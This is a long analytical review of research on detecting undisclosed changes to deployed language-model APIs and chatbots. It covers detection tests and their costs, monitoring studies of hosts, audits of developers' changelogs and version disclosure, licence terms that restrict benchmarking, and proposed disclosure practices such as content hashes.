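The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of changed models a test catches against the share of unchanged models it wrongly flags, as the tester moves the threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly picked changed model scores higher than a randomly picked unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

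| Method | Area under the curve | 95% interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap considerably, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that log probability tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions, but log probability tracking is more than 2,000 times cheaper. The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and, judging by the number of tokens each test needs, one sample per prompt per hour. Collecting ten samples every hour would cost about ten times as much, which for log probability tracking is still under $2 a year.

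The overall scores average results for barely altered variants with results for ruined ones, so they don't show what share of real updates a test would catch. The results for pruning are easier to interpret. Log probability tracking was reliable when about one weight in 1,000 was missing. The algebra questions were reliable only when about one in 16 was missing, and Model Equality Testing only when half were missing.

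Changes made with LoRA were hard for every method to detect. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. A developer would presumably train for longer to get a useful effect, which would also make the change easier to detect.

The 2026 paper used an expanded TinyChange with nine models and a wider range of changes. Border inputs scored 0.90 at $2.20 a year, and 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature 0, scored 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The settings and budget therefore explain part of its poor result in the first experiment, although the two experiments also used different sets of models. The $2.20 appears to cover a complete check of 15 requests every hour, so it is not directly comparable with the $0.14.

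These results support the claim that outsiders can cheaply detect small changes to weights, at least in small models. Chauvin and colleagues have also found suspected changes on live services. But the TinyChange benchmark includes only changes to weights, and many of the corrections described so far were new system prompts, adjusted classifiers or changes in routing.

### What a detected change leaves open

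A change in settings can look like a change of model. Miao, Huang and colleagues studied this for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026). Their test asks a model five questions, 50 times each. Each question has the model choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. The test then compares the tallies of answers with stored tallies from a trusted source. It distinguished well between 16 recent models, and an audit cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced.

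Miao and colleagues then kept the model the same and changed only its settings. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits, but the other three models often failed. With larger changes, such as an added persona, GPT-6 Sol failed every time. They conclude that the test alone cannot show whether a discrepancy comes from a different model, a search tool or another part of the system.

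These tests can detect a hidden change to a system prompt, but they can't show that the system prompt is what changed. They also can't show what the provider intended, so the number of changes they detect can't be treated as the number of corrections. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause. That makes sense for researchers who need reproducible results.

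Detecting a change also doesn't show that it matters to anyone. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. Log probability tracking can detect a change after one step of training on one conversation, when the model's advice about ibuprofen may be exactly the same as before. The more sensitive a test is, the greater the number of trivial changes it will detect. A sensible auditor would use an inexpensive, sensitive test to detect changes and then run a behavioural test on the subjects that matter.

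Most of these tests also examine the API rather than the finished product. Anthropic put its 100-word cap in Claude Code's system prompt, so a tester who sent "x" directly to the underlying model would not have detected it.

### Interventions that affect few requests

A developer can also alter the answers to a small class of requests and leave all the others alone. Anthropic expected Fable 5's hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If each random probe has a 0.03% chance of triggering an intervention, the chance that n probes trigger it at least once is

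1 − (1 − 0.0003)^n.

This reaches 95% at about 10,000 probes. On average, only three of those 10,000 answers would be altered.

The tester would still have to recognise an altered answer. If the change is so subtle that they spot only one altered answer in five, they need about 50,000 probes for the same 95% chance. They will also wrongly suspect some normal answers. If they do so 1% of the time, 10,000 probes produce about 100 false suspicions and three altered answers.

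The calculation assumes that the probes are as varied as ordinary traffic. Log probability tracking and border inputs are cheap because they repeat a few tiny prompts. If an intervention depends on the subject of the request, sending "x" 10,000 times is no more likely to trigger it than sending it once. These methods could detect new weights that apply to everyone, but not weights or instructions that the developer switches on only for flagged requests.

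Tests for partial substitution, in which a relay sends some requests to another model, deal with much larger shares of requests than the Fable 5 estimate. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) question a model about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where even its wrong answers are consistent. In simulations, their test caught 95% of cases when the relay diverted as few as 15% of requests, but that is 500 times the share in the Fable 5 estimate. Miao and colleagues can estimate the diverted share to within about two percentage points using 2,500 requests, but they assume that the relay diverts requests regardless of subject.

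Testers can do much better if they suspect a particular subject. If 30% of questions about training pipelines trigger an intervention, asking nine gives a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Testers then need a way to measure the harm, such as checking whether the model's code runs. If the intervention affected every question and cut the success rate from 80% to 60%, about 80 answers from before the change and 80 from after would usually reveal it. If it affected only 30% of the questions, the success rate would fall only to 74%, and testers would need nearly 800 answers from each period.

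A small research group could manage these numbers, but it would have to guess the subject and have answers from before the change. If the developer included the intervention from the first day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, no earlier answers exist. Outsiders would then have to compare the model with an unrestricted copy, which they usually can't get. A provider could also recognise monitoring queries and treat them differently.

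## What monitoring of live systems has found

These tests need answers from before a change, so somebody has to keep querying live systems without knowing whether they will change. Few people have done so for long. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran benchmark questions on five language models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

Two earlier studies by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou instead compared services at widely spaced dates. In 2022, before large language models were in wide commercial use, they reported significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services they tested. In 2023 they reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially within a few months. Chauvin and colleagues object that the second study compared explicitly different versions. Its results matter to a customer whose alias moved from one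 version to the next, but they are not evidence that OpenAI changed a model without saying so.

### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues used their log probability method to monitor live services. They sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers. The study ran for more than four months, but they monitored some endpoints for only part of that time. Monitoring time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, an average of just under three months per endpoint.

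Monitoring found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints and none on the other 160. The average rate was 0.86 per endpoint-year, or about one change per endpoint every 14 months. The copy of the model Hermes 4 405B hosted by Nebius had three suspected changes between August and October.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Upper limit on the true rate (95%) |
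|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.43 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | 30 |
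| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 1.1 |

The last column is calculated from the others. If the true rate of changes were above the limit, a monitor would detect this few or fewer less than 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that changes arrive independently at a constant rate and that the monitor detects them all.

For OpenAI, if the true rate is r changes per endpoint-year, the chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years is

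e^(−6.9r).

This falls to 5% when r is about 0.43. So OpenAI could have changed each endpoint about once every 28 months without the monitor finding anything. If the monitor detects only half of all changes, the limit doubles to 0.87, which is about the average for all ten providers. The 19 endpoints may also share servers and software. If one update tends to reach many of them at once, they provide less evidence than 19 separate systems would.

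The monitor found no changes to OpenAI's endpoints, so OpenAI is unlikely to have been changing them as often as Fireworks or Lambda apparently changed theirs, at least in ways the monitor could detect. It found none at DeepSeek either, but that is almost no evidence of stability, because it watched one endpoint for about five weeks. The order of the top four providers in the table is uncertain, since Crusoe's rate depends on a single change and Azure's on two.

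Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, though most of the observation time was also spent on these models. Chauvin and colleagues point out that customers might expect open-weight models to be the most stable. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly sell closed models, had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.27 per endpoint-year. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint-year. The rate for open-weight models was therefore about four times as high, though the closed-model rate is based on only three changes.

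One of those three involved GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. The monitor found no change over the same months in a dated GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI hosted, so Microsoft may have changed its own software and not the model's weights.

### What the alert rule would miss

The researchers used a much stricter rule for reporting a change on a live service than in the laboratory, because they could not confirm which live alarms were false.

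Each hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24, using the statistic S from the controlled tests. They reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average on that endpoint.

The first threshold excludes small changes. An S of 1.0 means that the log probabilities moved by 1.0 on average, so a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The invented update in the last section moved two tokens slightly and gave an S of 0.08, far below the threshold.

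The second threshold makes noisy endpoints hard to monitor. If S on an endpoint normally has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a change would have to raise S to 2.7 to trigger the rule.

Comparing daily averages can also miss slow or brief changes. If a company spreads a shift of 3.0 evenly over ten days, each day's average differs from the previous day's by only 0.3. If it makes the same shift at once but reverses it after six hours, that day's average moves by only 0.75. Anthropic has promised to roll out risky prompt changes gradually, which is good practice but would make them harder to detect with this method.

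Some changes don't affect the monitored reply. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times without changing how they begin. They consider such changes rare, which is plausible for changes to weights but not for classifiers that act only on certain subjects.

For these reasons, 0.86 probably underestimates how often the monitored endpoints changed in any way, though it may overestimate how often they changed in ways that mattered. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so a count of decisions would be slightly lower.

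### Whether the changes were announced

Chauvin and colleagues call the 37 changes undocumented, but they do not report comparing them with the providers' changelogs. They wrote to some providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

Nebius confirmed that it often changed its service but declined to explain particular changes, and the monitor later found seven changes on its endpoints. The company's answer is some of the best evidence that undisclosed changes are routine at some hosts, although a company that won't answer a researcher's question may have put the same information in its release notes.

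In the border input study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days, separately from their search of 131 endpoints for tied answers. They reported a change only if the answers stayed close to the original pattern for at least four days and then stayed far from it for at least as long. This rule would miss a change as short as Grok's 16-hour faulty update of July 2025.

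Eight of the 53 endpoints changed over 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the log probability study, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the endpoints and alert rules were different. A yearly rate based on only 23 days could also easily be far off.

One of the eight changes had a public explanation. On 29 January 2026 the host Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, and recorded the switch in its changelog. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin writes that the company did this "silently (though with a public announcement)". The switch was silent for customers who didn't read the changelog, who kept requesting the old model by name and got answers from the new one.

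Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI reported in its changelog for 23 January that it had redirected the model to a newer version, and the researchers suggest that the other two hosts may have done something similar. If so, Together AI's notice helps explain the changes, but it did not inform the customers of Hyperbolic or Atlas Cloud. The paper gives no public explanation for the remaining five changes.

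At least one in eight apparently silent changes was therefore public. That fraction comes from a single match, so we can't apply it to the 37 changes in the earlier study. Still, the match shows that an auditor should read the provider's changelog before calling a change undisclosed.

These studies also do not show whether hidden changes outnumber announced ones, because neither counts the changes that the same providers announced for the same endpoints over the same months. The answer would depend heavily on the endpoints. In 2026, OpenAI announced updates to its alias chat-latest about once a month, far more often than the average rate of detected changes in either study.

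### Changes with no decision behind them

Even an unannounced change may not be a correction. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring service called Stability Monitor, which sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. Most of the researchers work for Project VAIL, the company that built the service, so they have an interest in showing that customers need one.

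In November 2025 the service monitored several hosts of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model. It found no changes at Moonshot, the company that made the model, but nearly every new set of replies from another host, DeepInfra, triggered an alert.

DeepInfra very probably wasn't deliberately changing the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues note that differences between a host's servers can keep an endpoint somewhat unstable all the time. If each alert were counted as an update, DeepInfra would appear to change the model extremely often, even if nobody there had altered anything.

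The following month the service flagged a change at a third host, Parasail, which explained that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware provider. This is one of the few detected changes that a host has explained, and Parasail made it to keep the service running, not to alter the answers. Together AI's redirection from an old model to a new one was deliberate, but it may simply have been a way to retire the old model. None of the monitoring studies of hosts identifies a change that a provider has confirmed as a correction.

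Other studies compare endpoints with one another or with a reference copy. In 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. This suggests that hosts often serve something other than the exact original, but the study did not measure how often they change what they serve.

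*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes four small probes of live services. One repeated the same requests over 30 days under settings meant to remove randomness. Across the probes, behaviour varied over time, between languages and between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3. The paper uses these results to illustrate a problem, not to estimate how common it is. It concludes that outsiders can't cleanly attribute the variation to a particular mechanism. An even smaller test, in the LessWrong post *the name is not the model*, found that one date-stamped Gemini version, reached through OpenRouter, accepted far fewer harmful requests at the end of a twelve-day period than at the start.

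### Consumer chatbots

Nearly all of this monitoring used APIs, but most people use chatbots through an app or a website. Several studies have measured how much these forms of access differ.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to identical questions sent to the websites and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. The researchers tested seven systems on nine benchmarks and repeated every question five times. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites, and repeated answers agreed slightly less often there. The largest gap for ChatGPT was 19 points, for GPT-5.4 Thinking on questions that test common sense.

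The researchers then tried to make the APIs behave like the websites. Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly barely reduced the average gap, from 6.5 points to 6.4 in the systems they tried. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap.) Changing the temperature and the reasoning effort did not reliably help either. The researchers could not confirm that the website and the API used exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from different weights.

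A monitor therefore can't assume that the API, even with the right settings, shows what users see. It also has to allow for the websites' lower consistency, which makes a real change harder to distinguish from chance. Researchers who study medical advice have the same problem. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that most of them query the API, although they can't fully recreate a consumer chatbot's settings.

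Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied more serious harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a user's delusions. They had one AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs and ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT and with the API aliases that OpenAI provides for testing the same models. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and there was more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT.

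The behaviour of the API alias gpt-5-chat-latest also changed greatly between August and October 2025. In mid-August, a benchmark run recorded about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from the alias. In early October, a later run recorded more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar factor. Differences between the two runs could explain some of the change, but a general difference in method is unlikely to explain a reversal this large, because the results for GPT-4o through the API stayed about the same.

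This is probably the monitoring literature's best candidate for a correction, because the answers moved in a direction OpenAI had reason to want. It is harder to say whether the change was hidden. The alias was supposed to follow the model in ChatGPT, so customers should have expected it to change, and OpenAI had announced in early September that it would handle conversations with distressed people differently. Kirgis and colleagues do not trace the reversal to a particular update.

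The timing also makes the table's zero for OpenAI weak evidence about ChatGPT. In the same months that Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, the behaviour of gpt-5-chat-latest reversed and ChatGPT users discovered that OpenAI was routing their emotional messages to another model. The dated snapshots could have stayed stable through both events. Kirgis and colleagues point out that researchers had no way to test the routing at scale through software.

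*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' political judgments for 25 days. The scores given by Gemini and the Claude models drifted, but mostly by less than the chatbots differed from one another on the same day. Mistral's chatbot drifted most, which the researchers attribute to a change in its system. Some of the smaller drift may not have come from the developers. Chatbots that search the web can give new answers because the news has changed, and one apparent jump probably came from the researchers' decision to reorder their questions.

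None of these studies gives a yearly rate of change for the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps. Wang and colleagues sent each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other to keep updates from distorting the comparison, so they did not measure updates. They released their software so that others can monitor chatbots continuously, but they warn that companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of the websites.

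The websites are also slow to test. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, or 1,200 a day, to avoid burdening the companies or setting off their bot defences. At that pace, the 10,000 random probes needed for a good chance of triggering a safeguard as rare as Fable 5's would take more than eight days, and the company might have changed the system again by then.

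## What developers publish about changes

Monitoring can show that an endpoint changed, but someone has to read the company's documentation to find out whether it disclosed the change. Researchers have recently read this documentation for much of the industry.

The most specific attempt is the Silent Updates Scorecard by Abraham and Bucknall. They asked 29 questions about each of nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The questions include whether customers can pin an exact version, how much notice they get before a model is retired, and whether the changelog describes changes in behaviour. Most questions are worth one point, a few are worth more, and the maximum score is 37. They also asked four separate questions about each of seven hosts.

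The scores are based on more than 270 pieces of evidence, each recorded with a source, a date and the exact wording. Where a page had changed, the researchers looked up archived copies from up to a year earlier. They searched for counterexamples before accepting that no developer had earned a point on a question. One rater assigned all the scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each one but did not score the developers independently.

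OpenAI came first with 23 points and Meta last with 8. The average was 16.4. Small gaps in the ranking mean little. Cohere got 22 points, but this was a slightly larger share of the points open to it than OpenAI's 23, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere. Meta restricted access to its API during parts of the study, which limited what the researchers could check. A developer can also earn points for giving long notice before it retires a model, which doesn't help anyone learn about a new filter.

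The scores measure whether outsiders could see a change, not how many changes developers hid. Suppose one company changes its models twice in a year and documents neither change, while another makes 100 changes and documents 80. The second company deserves the higher score, even though it has 20 undocumented changes and the first has two. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. They suggest that future work could measure the share of deployed versions with no changelog entry, which would come closer to a count but would require continuous monitoring.

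### What the changelogs contain

The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What the developer publishes | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin one version | 5 of 9 |
| Changes in the behaviour of existing models | 4 of 9 or 3 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes, identified in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
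| A central list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Chatbot updates, in the changelog for programmers | 1 of 7 |
| The snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to check that a served answer comes from the evaluated version | 0 of 9 |

The paper gives the number of developers that document behaviour changes as four in its text and three in the score printed beside it. Either way, most don't, although nearly all keep a changelog. They record new models and prices much more reliably. This is unsurprising, since a company wants customers to know about a new model and has less to gain from announcing that an old one now refuses more requests.

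A developer may earn the point and still leave out most of its corrections. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code listed a fix to a message about emoji but not the 100-word cap on replies. Because the question is yes-or-no, a changelog that covers nine in ten behaviour changes scores the same as one that covers one in ten.

Outsiders can measure how often developers leave out changes when describing revisions to their safety frameworks, the public policies on how they will test and restrict dangerous models, much as they can with clinical trial registries. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of these frameworks with the developers' own accounts of the changes. The accounts left out 69% of 42 material changes to disclosure commitments under a strict rule and 29% under a lenient one. For 28 changes to the scope of evaluations, the figures were 46% and 25%. The strict estimates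 have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the difference between 69% and 46% may be due to chance. xAI published two drafts of its framework ten days apart in February 2025, and the researchers found no account of the changes between them.

These rates are for changes to policies and may be quite different for models. But developers' accounts of policy changes were incomplete even though developers know that anyone can compare two versions line by line. Changelogs for closed models, which nobody can check in this way, are unlikely to be much more complete.

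Developers publish the least about their chatbots. None of the seven developers with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot is behind it, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for programmers. A family name such as "GPT-5" doesn't identify the snapshot, because it covers many versions. OpenAI's dated entries for chat-latest now come fairly close to what Abraham and Bucknall wanted, but Abraham and Bucknall collected much of their evidence in May 2026, when OpenAI had barely begun the run of entries described earlier.

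### Tracing a GPT-5 answer back to its evaluation

A safety evaluation describes a system at one moment, so a later correction can make the results out of date. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a conference paper, argues from theory and experiments that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably show whether it will remain safe after an update. Outsiders therefore need to know which version a developer tested and whether it is the one they are using. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "chain of custody" for a link between these two versions that outsiders can check. They found no complete chain at any of the nine developers.

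Their main example is GPT-5, one of the best-documented systems in the sample. OpenAI's system card runs to about forty pages and gives safety scores by category for several variants. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether those scores apply to an answer she has just received:

1. She sends her question to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a dated snapshot in OpenAI's API, and gets an answer.
2. She looks for that snapshot in the system card. OpenAI reports scores there for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, without specifying which dated snapshots it tested. The chain breaks here.
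3. Even if OpenAI named the snapshot, she would have only the company's word that her answer came from it. She also could not check whether the system prompt and classifiers matched those in the evaluation.
4. She looks up the content policy for the evaluated system. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service, so she cannot tell which revision was in force for that version.

OpenAI could fix the second step by adding a line to the card. The third is much harder to fix because it requires evidence about computers that only OpenAI can inspect. The fourth seems least important, because a usage policy mostly tells customers what they may do, and a company has good reasons to apply one policy to all its models.

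The auditor could instead repeat the safety tests. Suppose OpenAI had reported 98% acceptable answers in some category and she got 94%. OpenAI might have corrected the model since its test, changed a classifier, or tested a different snapshot. She might also have used harder questions. To rule that out, she would need the original prompts and code, which companies rarely release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that only IBM had published enough for outsiders to reproduce its risk evaluation.

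Anthropic comes closest to fully linking its published evaluations to the version that customers use. Each of its model identifiers refers to a fixed snapshot, and in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 it states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities, it reported the highest result from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't describe the released version.

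Whether Anthropic deserves a zero for the whole chain depends on how strictly one reads the question. In their scoring notes, Abraham and Bucknall ask only that an outsider can use public information to connect the model in the API to a specific published evaluation. Anthropic arguably meets that standard for Opus 4.7. In their discussion, they also ask for a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers all match, which no developer offers. The stricter test is more useful for detecting hidden corrections, since a developer can tighten a classifier without changing the snapshot's name.

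### One name, ten releases

A lot can change behind a model's name even when the developer documents the changes, as with DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat. DeepSeek has offered the alias since May 2024. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the company's release notes list ten releases behind it over nineteen months, or about one every two months. At one point DeepSeek upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to DeepSeek V2.5 and kept both names so that customers' software would keep working.

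DeepSeek published these updates, so a customer who reads the release notes can work out which version answered on a given day. If a scientist reports results for "deepseek-chat" without a date, readers can't tell which of ten versions produced them. The notes record releases, so they might not reveal a small adjustment made between two releases.

When a customer uses a model through another company's service, the developer's documentation may not describe what the customer gets. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's service listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, while Amazon scheduled it to run for another eleven months. Someone who checked only the developer's page would think these models were no longer in use.

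Six of the seven hosts scored three points out of four, and Fireworks scored two. Despite the similar scores, what customers could learn differed greatly between hosts. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of each model it served, and only Replicate identified each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, which let customers check whether the deployment had changed. The other hosts could have disclosed precision too, since Together AI did so for the same kinds of models.

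Asking the model is a poor substitute for documentation. In a test through OpenRouter, *the name is not the model* compared two routes to what was nominally the same system. About one in ten refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" instruction that did not appear in the logged prompt. The model may have invented the instruction, or a hidden layer may have added it, and the person sending the request cannot tell which.

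### How the other audits compare

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews public documentation from seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 met the paper's full standard for a chain of custody, which requires a named version that the developer evaluated, an API identifier for the version being served, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or limits earlier safety claims.

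The third part matters most for small corrections. In the Scorecard, six of nine developers got credit for repeating safety evaluations on major releases. A developer could do that and still adjust its filters every week between releases, and customers would not know whether the old results still applied. Both audits found that the chain is missing, but they agree partly because they looked for much the same thing.

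Wan and colleagues' Transparency Index covers 100 indicators, only a few of which concern changes after release. Most concern matters such as training data, energy use and who uses the models. All 13 companies earned the point for a change log, but six had no versioning protocol (published rules for naming and retiring versions). The six were Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

The Index includes all nine of the Scorecard's developers except Cohere, which declined to take part. Four of these eight lacked a versioning protocol, which fits the Scorecard's finding that only five of nine developers documented how to pin a version. The Index's changelog results look more favourable, but it gives a point for having a changelog, while Abraham and Bucknall also examined what the changelogs contained.

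The Index also has indicators for whether a company discloses its models' numerical precision and the default system prompt for at least one product. These disclosures are a useful starting point for detecting corrections, but a prompt published once doesn't reveal later edits, and it can be incomplete, as Grok's apparently was.

The average score in the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This is weak evidence that companies became more secretive about changes to their models, because the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators, tightened others and kept only nine unchanged. The group of indicators that contains the change log and versioning protocol averaged 69%, among the highest of any group. Abraham and Bucknall cite the Index as finding that disclosure after deployment was one of the weakest areas, but that applies to information about usage and impact, which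 averaged 25% and 29%, not to change logs.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to find the information themselves, by hand and with an AI agent. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that people had overlooked. So specialists may miss information a company has published even when they are looking for it.

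The Index also gives some idea of how reliable the Scorecard's single rater is. Two people scored each company on each indicator, and they disagreed in 138 of 1,300 cases. If a second rater disagreed with the Scorecard as often, they would dispute about 27 of its roughly 260 scores. That could easily change the order in the middle of the ranking, but it probably wouldn't overturn the finding that hardly any developer marks safety-relevant changes.

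A larger risk is that the Scorecard missed some disclosures. Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial scores, and the average score rose by almost ten points out of 100 after the companies clarified or added to their disclosures. Abraham and Bucknall do not mention a similar exchange with developers.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Outsiders who can't find what they need in the documentation can test the system themselves, if the developer's terms allow it. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking, or measuring a system's performance on a set of tests. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, prohibiting use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses about competing products, which the researchers think could plausibly cover benchmarking. They scored both kinds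 of restriction as zero.

Of nine developers, one bans benchmarking outright and five have terms that might be used against it. The two kinds of terms would affect different people. A university researcher who scores Cohere's model for an article risks breaking the terms even if she has nothing to sell. A clause about competing products gives a rival laboratory obvious reason to worry, but probably not the same researcher. It is harder to say whether such a clause would apply to a start-up that sells monitoring services.

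A company can publish a great deal and still discourage testing. Cohere has one of the two best scores on the Scorecard but also the most explicit ban on testing. The three developers without such a restriction, Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, all scored 15 or less.

Abraham and Bucknall report one case of enforcement. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is one of Anthropic's most direct competitors, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would act against academics. Academics have continued to publish tests of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Nobody knows how many others dropped a project after reading the terms, because there is no record of tests that were never run.

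Hosts can add their own restrictions. Together AI, the only host in the sample that disclosed the numerical precision of its models, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Its customers can read what precision a model is supposed to use, but checking may break their contract, depending on how broadly the company interprets that phrase.

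## Disclosure practices and legal duties that would make corrections assessable

Even a tester with full permission can usually tell only that a system has changed. To assess a correction, outsiders would also need to know what the developer changed and why, and have some way to check the developer's account. Most of the practices that would help already exist at one company or another, usually for one part of one product.

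### Fixed names and content hashes

The host Replicate names each deployment by a content hash, a code that software calculates from every byte of a set of files. Changing a single weight changes the code. According to Abraham and Bucknall, customers can also keep using old versions by specifying their codes. An evaluator who wrote down a code in March can therefore send the same questions to the same version in September.

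Abraham and Bucknall conclude that fixed versions are technically feasible, which seems right. They also say the evaluator can verify that the two versions are identical bit for bit, but that depends on trusting Replicate, which calculates the hash on its own computers. The hash protects customers against a host that moves an old name to a new model without telling them, but only if the host reports the hash truthfully.

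A hash reflects only the files that go into it, so a hash of the weights alone would not change if the developer added a limit on reply length to the system prompt. A developer could return separate hashes for the weights, the prompt, the classifiers and the serving software with each answer. Customers would then see which part had changed, even if the developer kept its contents secret. The serving software should have its own hash because companies revise it constantly, and a single hash for everything would change so often that customers would learn to ignore it. The same would happen with OpenAI's system fingerprints if customers treated each one as a new model.

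Keeping old versions available is expensive, and a company may have had good reason to withdraw one. OpenAI, for example, would not want to keep offering the flattering version of GPT-4o to the public. But it could let researchers use that version to collect the earlier answers that most detection tests need.

### Changelogs that cover the whole system

A changelog is more useful for assessing corrections if it covers changes to prompts, classifiers and routing as well as new models. Each entry would need to include the date the change took effect, the versions and products it applied to, the part of the system that changed, the developer's aim and the share of requests the developer expected it to affect. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code includes some of this information for some changes.

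Changelogs are also more useful when software can read them automatically. Abraham and Bucknall found that two of nine developers publish one in this format. A monitoring service could check each alarm against its entries. If the service detected 40 changes at a host and the changelog accounted for 36, researchers could concentrate on the other four. At present they have to search the release notes by hand for all 40.

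Outsiders can also test parts of an entry. If a developer says that a new classifier affects only biology questions, they can check whether answers on other subjects have stayed the same. They can't test the stated motive, and they would have to detect any omitted change some other way.

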